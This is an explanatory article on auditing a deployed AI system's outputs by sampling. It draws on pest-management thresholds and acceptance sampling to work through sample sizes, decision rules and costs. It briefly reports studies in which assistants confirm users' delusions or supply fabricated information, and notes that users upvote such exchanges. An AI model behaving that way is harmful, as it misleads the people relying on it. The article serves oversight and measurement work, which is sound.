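# Auditing deployed AI outputs by sampling: sample sizes, decision thresholds and hotspots when harms are rare and clustered

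## What an audit of deployed outputs has to decide

An output audit checks what an AI system has produced in actual use. An auditor samples messages, conversations or actions from the system's logs, judges each against a written definition of harm, and decides from the number of harmful ones whether someone has to intervene, for instance by retraining the model, tightening a filter or cutting off a customer. The method is older than AI. Factory inspectors accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few pieces, and growers count the insects on a few dozen plants before deciding whether to spray the field. AI outputs are difficult to audit this way because the harms that matter most tend to be rare, clustered and hard for even a careful reader to recognise.

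Nobody can read all of a large service's output closely. A cheap filter can run over every message, but a defensible judgement requires a trained person or an expensive model to review the whole context. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest replaced most human labelling with a language model, which made the work about fifteen times faster and more than ten times cheaper. Pinterest still labels only a daily sample.

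User complaints can't replace an audit, because many harms go unreported and people seldom report material they went looking for. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. With chatbots, user feedback can even be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to exchanges that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to the average exchange.

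Tests before release can probe for failures that have not happened yet, which a sample of logs cannot do, but an auditor needs the logs to measure how often failures happen in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests built from examples chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. On one such set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an update to the GPT-5 model raised the share of acceptable answers from 27% to 92%, which cut failures by about nine tenths. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that failures in challenging mental-health conversations fell by 65%. Neither figure is the rate at which users meet a bad answer, because the test set is deliberately hard and the live figure is a relative change, reported without the failure rate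 before or after the update.

### Who carries out audits

Mostly the developers do. The published figures further down come from companies' studies of their own traffic, since they hold the logs.

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to give outsiders closer access as "embedded evaluators", staff of an independent body who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, including of customer data. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger Mowshowitz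 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Embedded evaluators also have a wider role than counting harmful outputs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they are meant to verify that a company keeps to its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training behind them.

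Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the engrossed text of the bill, SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the audit is annual. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a safety framework, and must assess its internal controls. The audit clause does not prescribe any sampling of outputs, but the auditor must describe the methodology, including any sampling used.

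### Unit, frame and rate

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to define the audit unit and the sampling frame. The audit unit is whatever the auditor samples and judges as a whole: a message, a conversation, an account, or an agent run (one complete attempt at a task by a system that takes actions on its own). The sampling frame is the list or log from which the auditor draws. Even a very large sample cannot reveal anything missing from the frame. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, sampled consumer traffic on Claude.ai, so their rates do not cover businesses that reach the model through their own software. Their first screening step also dropped conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That was reasonable for a study of people losing their own judgement, but an audit for misuse could not do the same, because those are conversations it needs to find.

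The harm rate is the share of audit units in a stated period that contain the defined harm. Changing the unit, the period or the definition changes the rate, even if the system's behavior stays the same.

All the worked examples from here on use the same invented service and figures. The service handles 10 million conversations a week, spread over many accounts and 2,000 customer applications (products that other firms have built on the model), for an average of 5,000 conversations per application. A harm rate of 0.1% per conversation would mean 10,000 harmful conversations a week.

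### Published rates, and what the unit does to them

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the definitions differ. The user figure counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls these initial estimates that may change materially. They measure signs of distress in the conversation, so an auditor of the model's conduct would still have to count the bad replies.

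For the two psychosis figures, the user rate divided by the message rate equals the average number of messages per active user divided by the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. This follows from the definitions and needs no assumption about behaviour. The ratio here is about 7, though the published figures are rounded so coarsely that anything from 4 to 15 would fit. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, a number made up for the example, the average flagged user would have sent ten flagged messages. Those ten come from one person in one week, so an auditor who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too sure of the result.

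Sharma and colleagues found severe "reality distortion potential" (for example, the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information) in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic gives this rate as roughly 1 in 1,300, with 1 in 2,100 for severe distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for severe distortion of actions. At 0.076%, the invented service would have 7,600 such conversations a week.

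The study rates a conversation's potential to mislead because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. The researchers found signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who come to regret something often do not return to the chat to say so.

One overall figure also hides large differences between topics. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any type was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in the chart on Anthropic's page) and below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. If programmers left the service, the overall rate would jump even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

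A rate can also weight its units. Dobi and colleagues judge posts but measure the share of *views* that went to violating ones:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views of post j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Take a thousand posts with one violation among them. Per post the rate is 0.1%. If that one post drew half of all the views, the rate per view is 50%.

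No unit is right for every audit. Small units are quick to judge, but they split up the evidence. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that build up over time, and OpenAI likewise describes signals of risk as sometimes spread across messages. A whole account shows the pattern but takes far more reading per unit. The action under consideration is a sensible guide to choosing the unit. An auditor who may suspend accounts needs a rate per account, while one who may ask for the model to be retrained is better served by conversations.

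### From costs to an action

In integrated pest management (IPM), growers try to spray only when spraying pays for itself. *Sampling Insect Populations for the Purpose of IPM Decision Making* (Binns and Nyrop, 1992) calls the complete procedure for making that decision a control decision rule. The rule includes at least a procedure for assessing pest density and an economic threshold, and often a forecast of the right time to sample.

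An audit of AI outputs can follow the same steps. The auditor first works out the break-even rate, at which the damage an intervention prevents equals what the intervention costs, and sets the threshold for acting somewhat below it, because an intervention takes time to work. The auditor then counts the harmful outputs in a sample and compares the count with the threshold to decide whether to intervene. The intervention has to be agreed on beforehand, or the audit will only produce a statistic.

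When harms are rare, a sample is a less reliable basis for estimating the total number of harmful conversations. If 0.1% of the invented service's conversations are harmful and the auditor reads a sample of 1,000, the auditor will find one harmful conversation on average, but has a 37% chance of finding none. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore only weak evidence that the service has no harmful conversations.

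When harms are clustered, an audit can miss them or lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose that all 10,000 harmful conversations come from just two of the 2,000 applications. An auditor who picks 20 applications at random and reads everything in them will read about 100,000 conversations and have a 98% chance of missing both harmful applications. An auditor who draws 10,000 conversations at random from the whole week will find about ten harmful ones and get the overall rate roughly right. But the overall rate doesn't show that the harm is confined to two customers, so it could lead to retraining the model for everyone, which is a poor way to fix the problem.

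The count can also be wrong because the judge, whether a person or a model, sometimes mislabels outputs. When harm is rare, even a tiny false positive rate can greatly inflate the count. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about as many false detections as real ones. Missed harms lower the count.

### Two wrong decisions and two curves

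An auditor who works from a sample can raise a false alarm, by intervening when the true rate is below the threshold, or miss an alarm, by failing to intervene when it is above. At a fixed sample size, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other, so calling a plan "95% reliable" means little without specifying which error the figure refers to and at what true rate.

The operating characteristic curve plots, for every possible true harm rate, the probability that an auditor who follows the plan ends with "no action". Binns and Nyrop describe a typical curve as near 1 when the true rate is far below the threshold, about 0.5 when it is close to the threshold, and near 0 when it is far above. A perfect plan's curve would drop vertically from 1 to 0 at the threshold, but a real plan's curve slopes. At harm rates below the threshold, the distance from the curve up to 1 is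 the chance of a false alarm. At rates above it, the height of the curve is the chance of a missed alarm.

A second curve, the average sample number, shows how many units the auditor expects to check before reaching a decision at each true rate. For a plan with a fixed sample, the curve is flat. If the auditor may stop once the answer is clear in either direction, the curve usually peaks near the threshold, where a clear answer takes the most units to reach, and falls on both sides.

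Suppose the invented service has a threshold of 0.1% and the auditor can choose between two plans. Under the small plan, the auditor reads 1,000 conversations and acts if at least one is harmful. Under the large plan, the auditor reads up to 10,000 and acts if ten are harmful, stopping at the tenth because further reading can't change the decision.

| True harm rate | Small plan: chance of no action | Large plan: chance of no action | Large plan: average number read |
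|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 82% | over 99% | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 97% | 10,000 |
| 0.10% | 37% | 46% | 8,700 |
| 0.15% | 22% | 7% | 6,600 |
| 0.20% | 14% | 0.5% | 5,000 |

The two middle columns are operating characteristic curves read at five points, and the last column is an average sample number. The figures assume that the auditor draws conversations one at a time at random from the whole week, and that the judge makes no mistakes. At half the threshold, 0.05%, the small plan raises a false alarm 39% of the time and the large plan 3%. At twice the threshold, the small plan fails to raise the alarm in 14% of audits and the large plan in about 0.5%. Close to 0.1%, both plans raise the alarm roughly half the time, but a wrong decision there does little harm.

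The last column falls steadily because the large plan allows an early stop only when the results are bad. An auditor who could also stop early when the results are good would read fewer outputs in the top rows of the table too.

Binns and Nyrop complained that papers proposing sampling plans of this type often printed the stopping rule without either curve. A reader of such a plan knows when to stop counting but not how often the answer will be wrong. An auditor who has both curves can choose between the two plans by deciding whether fewer false and missed alarms justify reading up to 9,000 more conversations each week.

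## Setting the intervention threshold from costs

In the last example, we assumed a threshold of 0.1%. Growers calculate theirs from the cost of spraying and how much of the crop it saves, and an auditor can do the same for a stricter filter.

The idea dates from 1959, when the Californian entomologist Vernon Stern and three colleagues wanted to curb the overuse of DDT and other new insecticides. Insects were developing resistance, and the sprays also killed the predators that had kept other pests down. Stern's group proposed that growers tolerate pests until the damage was about to justify the cost of control. The economic injury level was their name for the lowest pest density that causes enough damage to justify that cost. The economic threshold was the lower density at which a grower should act to stop a growing population from reaching the injury level. *Economic Injury Levels in Theory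 and Practice* (Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley, 1986) credits the concept's survival partly to its simplicity, but faults Stern's group for never breaking economic damage down into parts that a grower could measure. No one published a calculated injury level until more than a decade after the 1959 proposal.

### The break-even rate

The economic injury level is a break-even rate. For a treatment that removes only part of the pest population, the formula is

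EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, explains the terms with an imaginary beetle that feeds on apples:

- C is the cost of the treatment, here $20 to spray one tree.
- V is the value of the crop, $1.50 per pound of apples.
- I is the injury per pest, five damaged apples for every beetle on the tree.
- D is the loss per unit of injury, half a pound for every damaged apple.
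- K is the share of the injury that the treatment prevents, 0.9.

Each beetle therefore costs the grower 5 × 0.5 × $1.50 = $3.75, and spraying saves 90% of that, about $3.38. At $20 a tree, spraying pays for itself when there are at least about six beetles per tree. In general, a density θ causes a loss of V × I × D × θ, and treatment prevents a share K of that loss. Setting the saving equal to C and solving for θ gives the formula.

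For the invented service, suppose that tightening the filters for one week costs $120,000 and prevents 60% of harmful conversations. Suppose too that each harmful conversation gives one person bad advice (I = 1), that one in 50 of those people acts on it (D = 0.02), and that each person who does loses $10,000 (V). An average harmful conversation then costs $200, and the filter breaks even at

120,000 / (200 × 0.6) = 1,000 harmful conversations a week.

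Out of 10 million conversations, that is 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold assumed earlier. D is probably the hardest of these figures to get from transcripts.

The formula also assumes that damage rises in proportion to the number of harmful conversations, so the thousandth does as much damage as the first. Crop damage often doesn't rise this way. *The Joint Economic Impact Level (jEIL)* (Flöhr, Stenberg and Egan, 2020) uses a curve fitted to strawberry fields with tarnished plant bugs, in which the plants lose no weight until there are about 0.76 young bugs per blossom cluster and spraying breaks even at 0.85. A person who acts on bad advice has no such buffer. The company's own costs may jump once a newspaper or regulator takes notice.

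Using a single figure of $200 per harm also hides differences in severity. Pedigo and colleagues solve a similar problem in soybeans, where the green cloverworm, a leaf-eating caterpillar, does three quarters of its eating in its last stage of growth. They count "injury equivalents", where one equivalent is the damage one caterpillar does over a full life. In their example, a sample of 20 mostly young caterpillars comes to about 2.9 equivalents. An auditor could likewise count a $20 harm as a tenth of a unit and a $2,000 harm as ten units, then compare the weighted total with the same threshold of 1,000.

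### Acting before the rate gets there

The auditor should act further below 0.01% the faster the harm rate is rising and the longer the filter takes to work. Pedigo and colleagues divide the delay into the time needed to decide, to put the measure in place, and for the measure to take effect. In an audit, the time to decide includes drawing and judging the sample. The delay starts when the sampled conversations take place, because the rate may have been rising since then.

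If the rate doubles every τ weeks and the whole delay lasts d weeks, the rate grows by a factor of 2^(d/τ) in the meantime. So

action threshold = EIL × 2^(−d/τ)

If the harm rate doubles every two weeks, and sampling and response together take two weeks, the rate doubles once during the delay, so the auditor has to act at half the break-even rate. That threshold is 0.005% (1 in 20,000), or 500 harmful conversations a week.

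Soybean growers use a threshold of this kind against aphids. According to Seiter, spraying breaks even at 674 aphids per plant, and entomologists recommend acting at 250 so that growers have about a week before aphids reach the break-even level. The calculated figure was 273, which implies that aphids multiply about two and a half times in a week. Where a pest's growth is hard to predict, a common rule of thumb is to act at 75% of the break-even level. That would be too late for the invented service, because if an auditor acted at 0.0075%, the rate would reach 0.015% before the filter took effect.

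Acting early assumes that the growth will continue. If the rate instead stays at 0.005%, a week of tighter filters costs $120,000 and prevents 300 harmful conversations, worth $60,000. Pedigo and colleagues warn that a longer delay makes this mistake more likely, because the grower must act on a longer-range forecast. They also define the economic threshold as the latest moment for action, which need not be the best one. In the example, the filter prevents none of the about 1,440 harmful conversations that take place during the two-week delay.

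### What happens when an input is wrong

Few auditors will know these inputs precisely. The table shows the correct action threshold when the true value of one input is a third or three times its assumed value and the others are accurate.

| Input and assumed value | If really one third | If really three times |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the intervention, $120,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Cost of a harmful conversation, $200 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 60,000 |
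| Share of harms prevented, 60% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 33,000 (at 100%, the maximum) |
| Doubling time, two weeks | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 12,600 |
| Delay, two weeks | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 80,000 |

An error in a cost changes the threshold by the same factor. Timing errors have asymmetric effects because the delay and the doubling time appear in an exponent. If the response takes six weeks instead of two, the rate doubles three times instead of once before the filter works, and the threshold falls to a quarter of its original value. A response three times faster than planned raises the threshold by only about 60%. Errors can also multiply, so an auditor who sets the cost of the filter three times too high and the cost of harm three times too low will set the threshold nine times too high.

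Underestimating the harm can cost far more than overestimating it, because an unnecessary week of filtering wastes at most the $120,000 it costs, while the loss from wrongly doing nothing has no such limit. Suppose the rate is steady at 0.009%, just under the assumed break-even rate, so the auditor does nothing. If a harmful conversation really costs $600, the filter would have prevented $324,000 of harm a week for $120,000, so doing nothing wastes $204,000 a week. Now suppose the rate is steady at 0.011%, so the auditor acts, but a harmful conversation really costs only $67. The filter then prevents about $44,000 of harm a week and wastes $76,000.

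### Deciding when the rate is uncertain

The calculations above treat the harm rate as known. A sample only makes some rates more believable than others, so the auditor has to decide how probable a high rate must be before acting.

*Sequential testing of complementary hypotheses about population density* (Rincon, McCabe and Crowder, 2025) gives a rule for this, taken from earlier work by Cressie and Morgan. The rule uses four losses, each labelled with two digits. The first digit is the decision (1 for acting, 0 for not acting) and the second is the truth (1 if the rate is above the threshold, 0 if it is below).

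Suppose the hypothetical service has either 500 or 2,000 harmful conversations a week, the rate is steady, and the auditor is deciding whether to tighten the filters for one week. Because the rate isn't growing, the threshold is the break-even rate of 1,000 harmful conversations a week.

| Decision | Rate below threshold (500 a week) | Rate above threshold (2,000 a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the filters | L10 = $160,000 (false alarm) | L11 = $280,000 |
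| No action | L00 = $100,000 | L01 = $400,000 (missed alarm) |

None of the four losses is zero. L11, the loss when the auditor rightly acts, is the $120,000 for the filter plus the cost of the 40% of harms that get through it. L10, the loss from a false alarm, has the same two parts, but the second is smaller because there was less harm to prevent. L01, the loss from a missed alarm, is the full cost of the harm that continues. L00 is the cost of the harm that remains when the auditor rightly leaves the filters alone.

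Let p be the probability that the rate is above the threshold. Acting has the lower expected loss when

L11 × p + L10 × (1 − p) < L01 × p + L00 × (1 − p)

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p > (L10 − L00) / ((L10 − L00) + (L01 − L11))

L10 − L00 is the extra cost of a false alarm, here $60,000, and L01 − L11 is the extra cost of a missed alarm, here $120,000. The auditor should therefore act once the probability of a high rate exceeds 60,000 / 180,000, or one third. If the high rate were 10,000 a week, a missed alarm would add $1.08 million, and a probability of about 5% would be enough. Requiring 95% certainty before acting would make sense only if a false alarm cost nineteen times as much as a missed one.

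The rule matches the break-even calculation. At a probability of one third, the expected number of harmful conversations is one third of 2,000 plus two thirds of 500, or 1,000. The two match because each additional harmful conversation adds the same $200.

The auditor estimates the probability of the high rate by combining the sample with their prior belief. Rincon and colleagues advise starting at 50% when there is no earlier information. Suppose an auditor starts there and reads 10,000 random conversations without making a mistake. If none is harmful, the probability of the high rate falls to 18%, so the auditor leaves the filters alone. If one is harmful, the probability is 47%, which is above one third, so the auditor acts. An auditor who started at 10%, perhaps because earlier weeks had been quiet, would need to find three harmful conversations before acting.

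An auditor who reports only "act" or "don't act" hides this starting belief, which can lead two honest auditors to disagree. Auditors should ideally record the belief and the four losses before drawing the sample. Rincon and colleagues update the probability after every new batch of data, which lets an auditor stop sampling early, as a later section describes.

### Existing safeguards and side effects

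Predators, parasites, disease and weather usually kill some of the insects in a pest population before they do their full damage, so a count that ignores natural enemies can lead a grower to spray for an outbreak that would have collapsed by itself. Pedigo and colleagues describe a correction that weights the damage an insect could do at each later life stage by its chance of surviving to that stage. The corrected threshold rises when natural enemies are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. In *Pear psylla and natural enemy thresholds for successful integrated pest management*, DuPont, Strohm and colleagues (2023) calculated economic injury levels for this pest in Washington and Oregon pear orchards from the costs of downgraded fruit and management. They also worked out thresholds for the pest's natural enemies.

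A safeguard that is already running, such as a team that suspends abusive accounts, can justify a higher action threshold by slowing the growth of harm. If the team's work means that harm doubles every four weeks instead of every two, harm grows by only about 40% during the same two-week delay, and the threshold rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 14,000. If the team falls behind, the threshold should come back down.

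Treatment can also do damage. Broad-spectrum insecticides kill the pest's natural enemies along with the pest, and can kill the bees that pollinate the crop. Similarly, a tighter filter refuses some legitimate requests. Suppose the $120,000 left out those refusals, and the filter wrongly blocks 10,000 conversations a week, each costing a user $6 in lost time. The intervention's true cost is then $180,000, which moves break-even to 1 in 6,700 and the action threshold to 1 in 13,300.

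Adding the side effect to C works when there is only one possible treatment. With several, choosing one changes the value of the others. For fields that need both pest control and pollination, Flöhr and colleagues therefore calculate the gain from doing nothing, controlling the pest, bringing in pollinators, or doing both. They do this for each combination of pest and pollinator density, rather than giving a single formula, and choose the most profitable option. Their model can include a fall in pollinators after spraying.

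Flöhr and colleagues' strawberry example is a weak test of that last feature, because it assumes that spraying does not harm the pollinators. When spraying was cheap, the joint calculation gave almost the same advice as two separate thresholds. When they raised the price of spraying tenfold, the advice began to differ somewhat.

Suppose the company running the invented service can also suspend the worst accounts, which costs $40,000 a week and prevents half of all harmful conversations. At 1,000 harmful conversations a week, the total weekly loss without suspensions is $200,000 whether or not the company tightens the filters. Suspending the accounts alone lowers the total to $140,000. Doing both raises it back to $200,000, because the filters then have only half as much harm left to prevent. If tighter filters still remove 60% of what remains, they are not worth adding to the suspensions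 until the rate before suspensions reaches 2,000 a week. An auditor who calculates a threshold for each remedy separately would tighten the filters at 1,000 a week, half the rate at which they become worth adding.

### When nobody can agree on a price

Pest management assumes that some level of pests and injury is tolerable, according to the textbook chapter *Economic decision rules for IPM* (2010). That assumption is harder to apply to mosquitoes that spread disease. Seiter writes that no level of malaria infection is reasonably tolerable, and Pedigo and colleagues call human life priceless and think it virtually impossible to set an economic limit on controlling most medical pests.

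A health officer setting a threshold for mosquitoes lacks both a price for each case of disease and a figure for how much disease a given number of mosquitoes causes. Infection Control Today's *Mosquito monitoring has limited utility dengue control study finds* describes research that found no association between one-off counts of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries dengue, and people's risk of infection. Repeated counts did a little better, as people whose homes had adult mosquitoes over time were between 1% and 30% more likely to show signs of new infection in blood tests. The researchers suggest that programmes consider monitoring human cases instead. An auditor of severe AI harms could face the same difficulty. If the number of dangerous answers is a poor guide to the number of people hurt, the auditor can't derive a sound threshold from a count of answers, whatever the price per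 injury.

Where that link is known, the argument for pricing is that every threshold implies a price anyway. Suppose a company refuses to put a value on preventing conversations that help someone plan a poisoning, but promises to tighten its filters whenever such conversations exceed one in a million, or ten a week. If the tighter filter costs $120,000 and prevents six of the ten, the company is willing to pay $20,000 to prevent one. A limit of one in 10 million would imply a price of $200,000. Unless the company calculates these prices, it could easily spend $200,000 to prevent one case of a harm while refusing to spend $20,000 to prevent an equally bad one.

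Health economists can compare programmes without putting a price on a life. Mills (1994), in *The economics of vector control strategies for controlling tropical diseases*, distinguishes health effects, such as fewer illnesses and deaths, from weighted measures of them, such as quality-adjusted life years (years of life, counted for less when spent in poor health), and from benefits in money. An official can rank mosquito programmes by their cost per death avoided. But to decide how far down the list to keep spending, the official also needs either a fixed budget or a limit on the cost per death avoided, and setting that limit puts a price on avoiding a death.

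The main argument for a fixed ceiling is that an AI company pays for the filter, while users and strangers bear much of the harm. A grower bears both the cost of spraying and any crop loss, so has good reason to estimate both honestly. If an AI company estimates the harm itself, it can raise its own threshold by choosing a low figure, and honest estimates can easily differ by a factor of three. A regulator can limit this by setting the ceiling in advance.

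The threshold is also harder to calculate when the harm is severe. Flöhr and colleagues cap the loss from pests at the full value of the crop, which is sensible for strawberries. A harm that might kill many people has no obvious cap, so the threshold would depend mostly on a guess about the worst case. Pedigo and colleagues make a related argument that when pests only spoil a plant's appearance, any money value for the loss is subjective and therefore much less useful.

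The drawback of a ceiling is that it ignores how the intervention affects everyone else. If the usual rate of harm lies above the ceiling, the company has to keep its strictest filters on permanently, and people with legitimate questions about poisons go without answers. Pedigo and colleagues observe that for the most severe pests, a calculated threshold may do little to improve the decision but is still useful for judging how well a control programme is working. An audit of severe AI harms would probably serve the same purpose, by checking how well the permanent safeguards are working.

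For severe harms the ceiling still seems the better choice, mainly because of who bears the loss, as long as whoever sets it also publishes the price it implies. The ceiling replaces the break-even rate, and the allowance for delay still applies. With the same two-week doubling time and two-week delay, a service with a ceiling of one in a million has to act when the rate reaches one in 2 million. That would be hard to enforce by sampling alone. Even if the rate were at the ceiling, an auditor who read 10,000 random conversations would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones.

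## How many outputs to check when harm is rare

The rarer the harm, the more outputs an auditor has to check. The number is easiest to calculate when the auditor draws conversations at random from the whole week, harmful conversations occur independently of one another, and the judge makes no mistakes. Clustering and misjudged conversations can both increase the number needed.

### What a clean sample rules out

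If a share θ of conversations is harmful, one random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − θ. All n conversations in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, which for small θ is almost exactly e^(−nθ). An auditor who wants at most a probability β of drawing such a clean sample sets e^(−nθ) equal to β and solves for n:

n = −ln(β) / θ

Ecologists use the same formula to decide how many sampling units to check for a rare species. In an example from Rincon and colleagues, a species averages 0.1 individuals per unit, and checking 30 units gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one individual proves that the species is there, which is what the ecologist wants to know. An auditor who finds one harmful conversation still doesn't know whether the rate is above the threshold, because one could turn up either way.

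The invented service has an action threshold of 1 in 20,000. With β at 5%, −ln(β) is about 3, so the auditor has to read about 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 conversations. Cutting β to 1% raises that to about 92,000.

The same formula also gives the highest plausible rate of harm when a sample contains none. If an auditor reads n conversations and finds no harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one audit in twenty would find no harm.

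| Conversations read, none harmful | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful conversations a week at that limit | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 | 61% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 5% |

The last column shows why a small clean sample is weak evidence. An auditor who reads 10,000 conversations will find no harm 61% of the time if the harm rate is at the threshold, and 78% of the time if it is half that. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only 56% confident in the lower one after 10,000 clean conversations, and 82% confident after 60,000.

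For the severe harms discussed above, with a ceiling of one in a million and an action threshold of one in 2 million, the formula gives a sample of 6 million conversations. This is more than necessary, because the auditor would be reading a large part of the week's traffic and never reads the same conversation twice. At a rate of one in 2 million, the week's traffic would contain five harmful conversations, and the auditor would need to read 4.5 million conversations, or 45% of the traffic, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The correction is negligible at the ordinary threshold, so the sample size there would be about the same for a service with ten times the traffic.

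A clean sample supports even weaker conclusions about parts of the service. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as one age group in a trial. A sample of 60,000 conversations spread over 2,000 applications averages 30 per application. If all 30 from one application are clean, the auditor can only rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 10 there.

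The rule also assumes that the auditor would recognise any harm in the sample. When a study reports "no serious adverse effects", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a judge recognises only half of the harmful conversations, the auditor needs 120,000 clean conversations instead of 60,000.

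### Using the upper limit as an estimate

An auditor who treats the upper limit as the harm rate can end up tightening the filter after finding nothing wrong. Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 conversations, finds no harm, and puts the upper limit of 3,000 harmful conversations a week into the cost calculation. The filter would then appear to prevent $360,000 of harm for $120,000, so the auditor would tighten it. The same would happen after any clean sample of fewer than 30,000 conversations, and a smaller sample would make the case for tightening look stronger.

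*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire when someone uses the result to make a decision. It recommends starting from what the analyst already knows and working with the full range of plausible rates, each weighted by how believable it is.

An auditor who starts by assuming ignorance of the harm rate still has to choose how to express that ignorance, and the choice can change the decision. Suppose the rate is steady, so the auditor should act if the expected rate is above the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 8,000 conversations contains no harmful outputs. If the auditor began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate is now about 1 in 8,000, and the auditor should act. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 100%. It gives an expected rate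 of about 1 in 16,000, so the auditor should leave the filters alone.

Earlier audits are a better starting point. If the auditor read 100,000 conversations last month and found three harmful ones, adding the 8,000 clean ones brings the estimate to about 1 in 36,000. This works only if the service and its users have not changed much.

### Allowing for a few harms

An auditor who reads 60,000 conversations and acts on the first harmful one will rarely miss a high rate of harm, but will raise many false alarms. If the true rate is 1 in 40,000, half the threshold, the sample will still contain at least one harmful conversation 78% of the time. Quality engineers address this by checking a larger sample and accepting a few defects.

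Their method, acceptance sampling, was popularized by the American engineers Harold Dodge and Harry Romig. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, the American military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet, because testing destroyed them, but shipping them all untested would have risked failures in battle. Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot and using the result to accept or reject the whole lot.

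A basic plan sets a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains c defects or fewer. To choose n and c, the inspector first picks a defect rate that is good enough to accept and a higher one that is bad enough to reject. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot at the good rate, which in an audit is a false alarm. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot at the bad rate, which is a missed alarm. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both.

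For the invented service, 1 in 40,000 is a reasonable choice for the good rate. That is 250 harmful conversations a week, and at that level a week of tighter filters would cost $120,000 and prevent only $30,000 of harm. The bad rate can be the break-even rate, 1 in 10,000, since the auditor wants to have acted by the time harm is that common. Suppose the auditor allows a 5% chance of error at each rate.

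For each possible acceptance number, the sample must then be large enough to keep missed alarms to at most 5% at the bad rate, and small enough to keep false alarms to at most 5% at the good rate.

| Act on at least | Acceptance number c | Smallest sample that limits missed alarms | Largest sample that limits false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful | 0 | 30,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 harmful | 1 | 47,400 | 14,200 |
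| 3 harmful | 2 | 63,000 | 32,700 |
| 4 harmful | 3 | 77,500 | 54,700 |
| 5 harmful | 4 | 91,500 | 78,800 |
| 6 harmful | 5 | 105,100 | 104,500 |
| 7 harmful | 6 | 118,400 | 131,400 |

In the top rows, no sample size meets both limits. At six harmful conversations, the two limits differ by only about 600 conversations, so the auditor can read 105,000 conversations and act on finding six or more harmful ones. The chance of acting at the good rate and the chance of failing to act at the bad rate are then each almost exactly 5%. On average, the sample would contain 2.6 harmful conversations at the good rate and 10.5 at the bad rate.

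The next table compares this plan with the one that acts on a single harmful conversation in 60,000.

| True harm rate | Harmful conversations a week | No action: 60,000 read, act on one | No action: 105,000 read, act on six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 250 | 22% | 95% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 5% | 57% |
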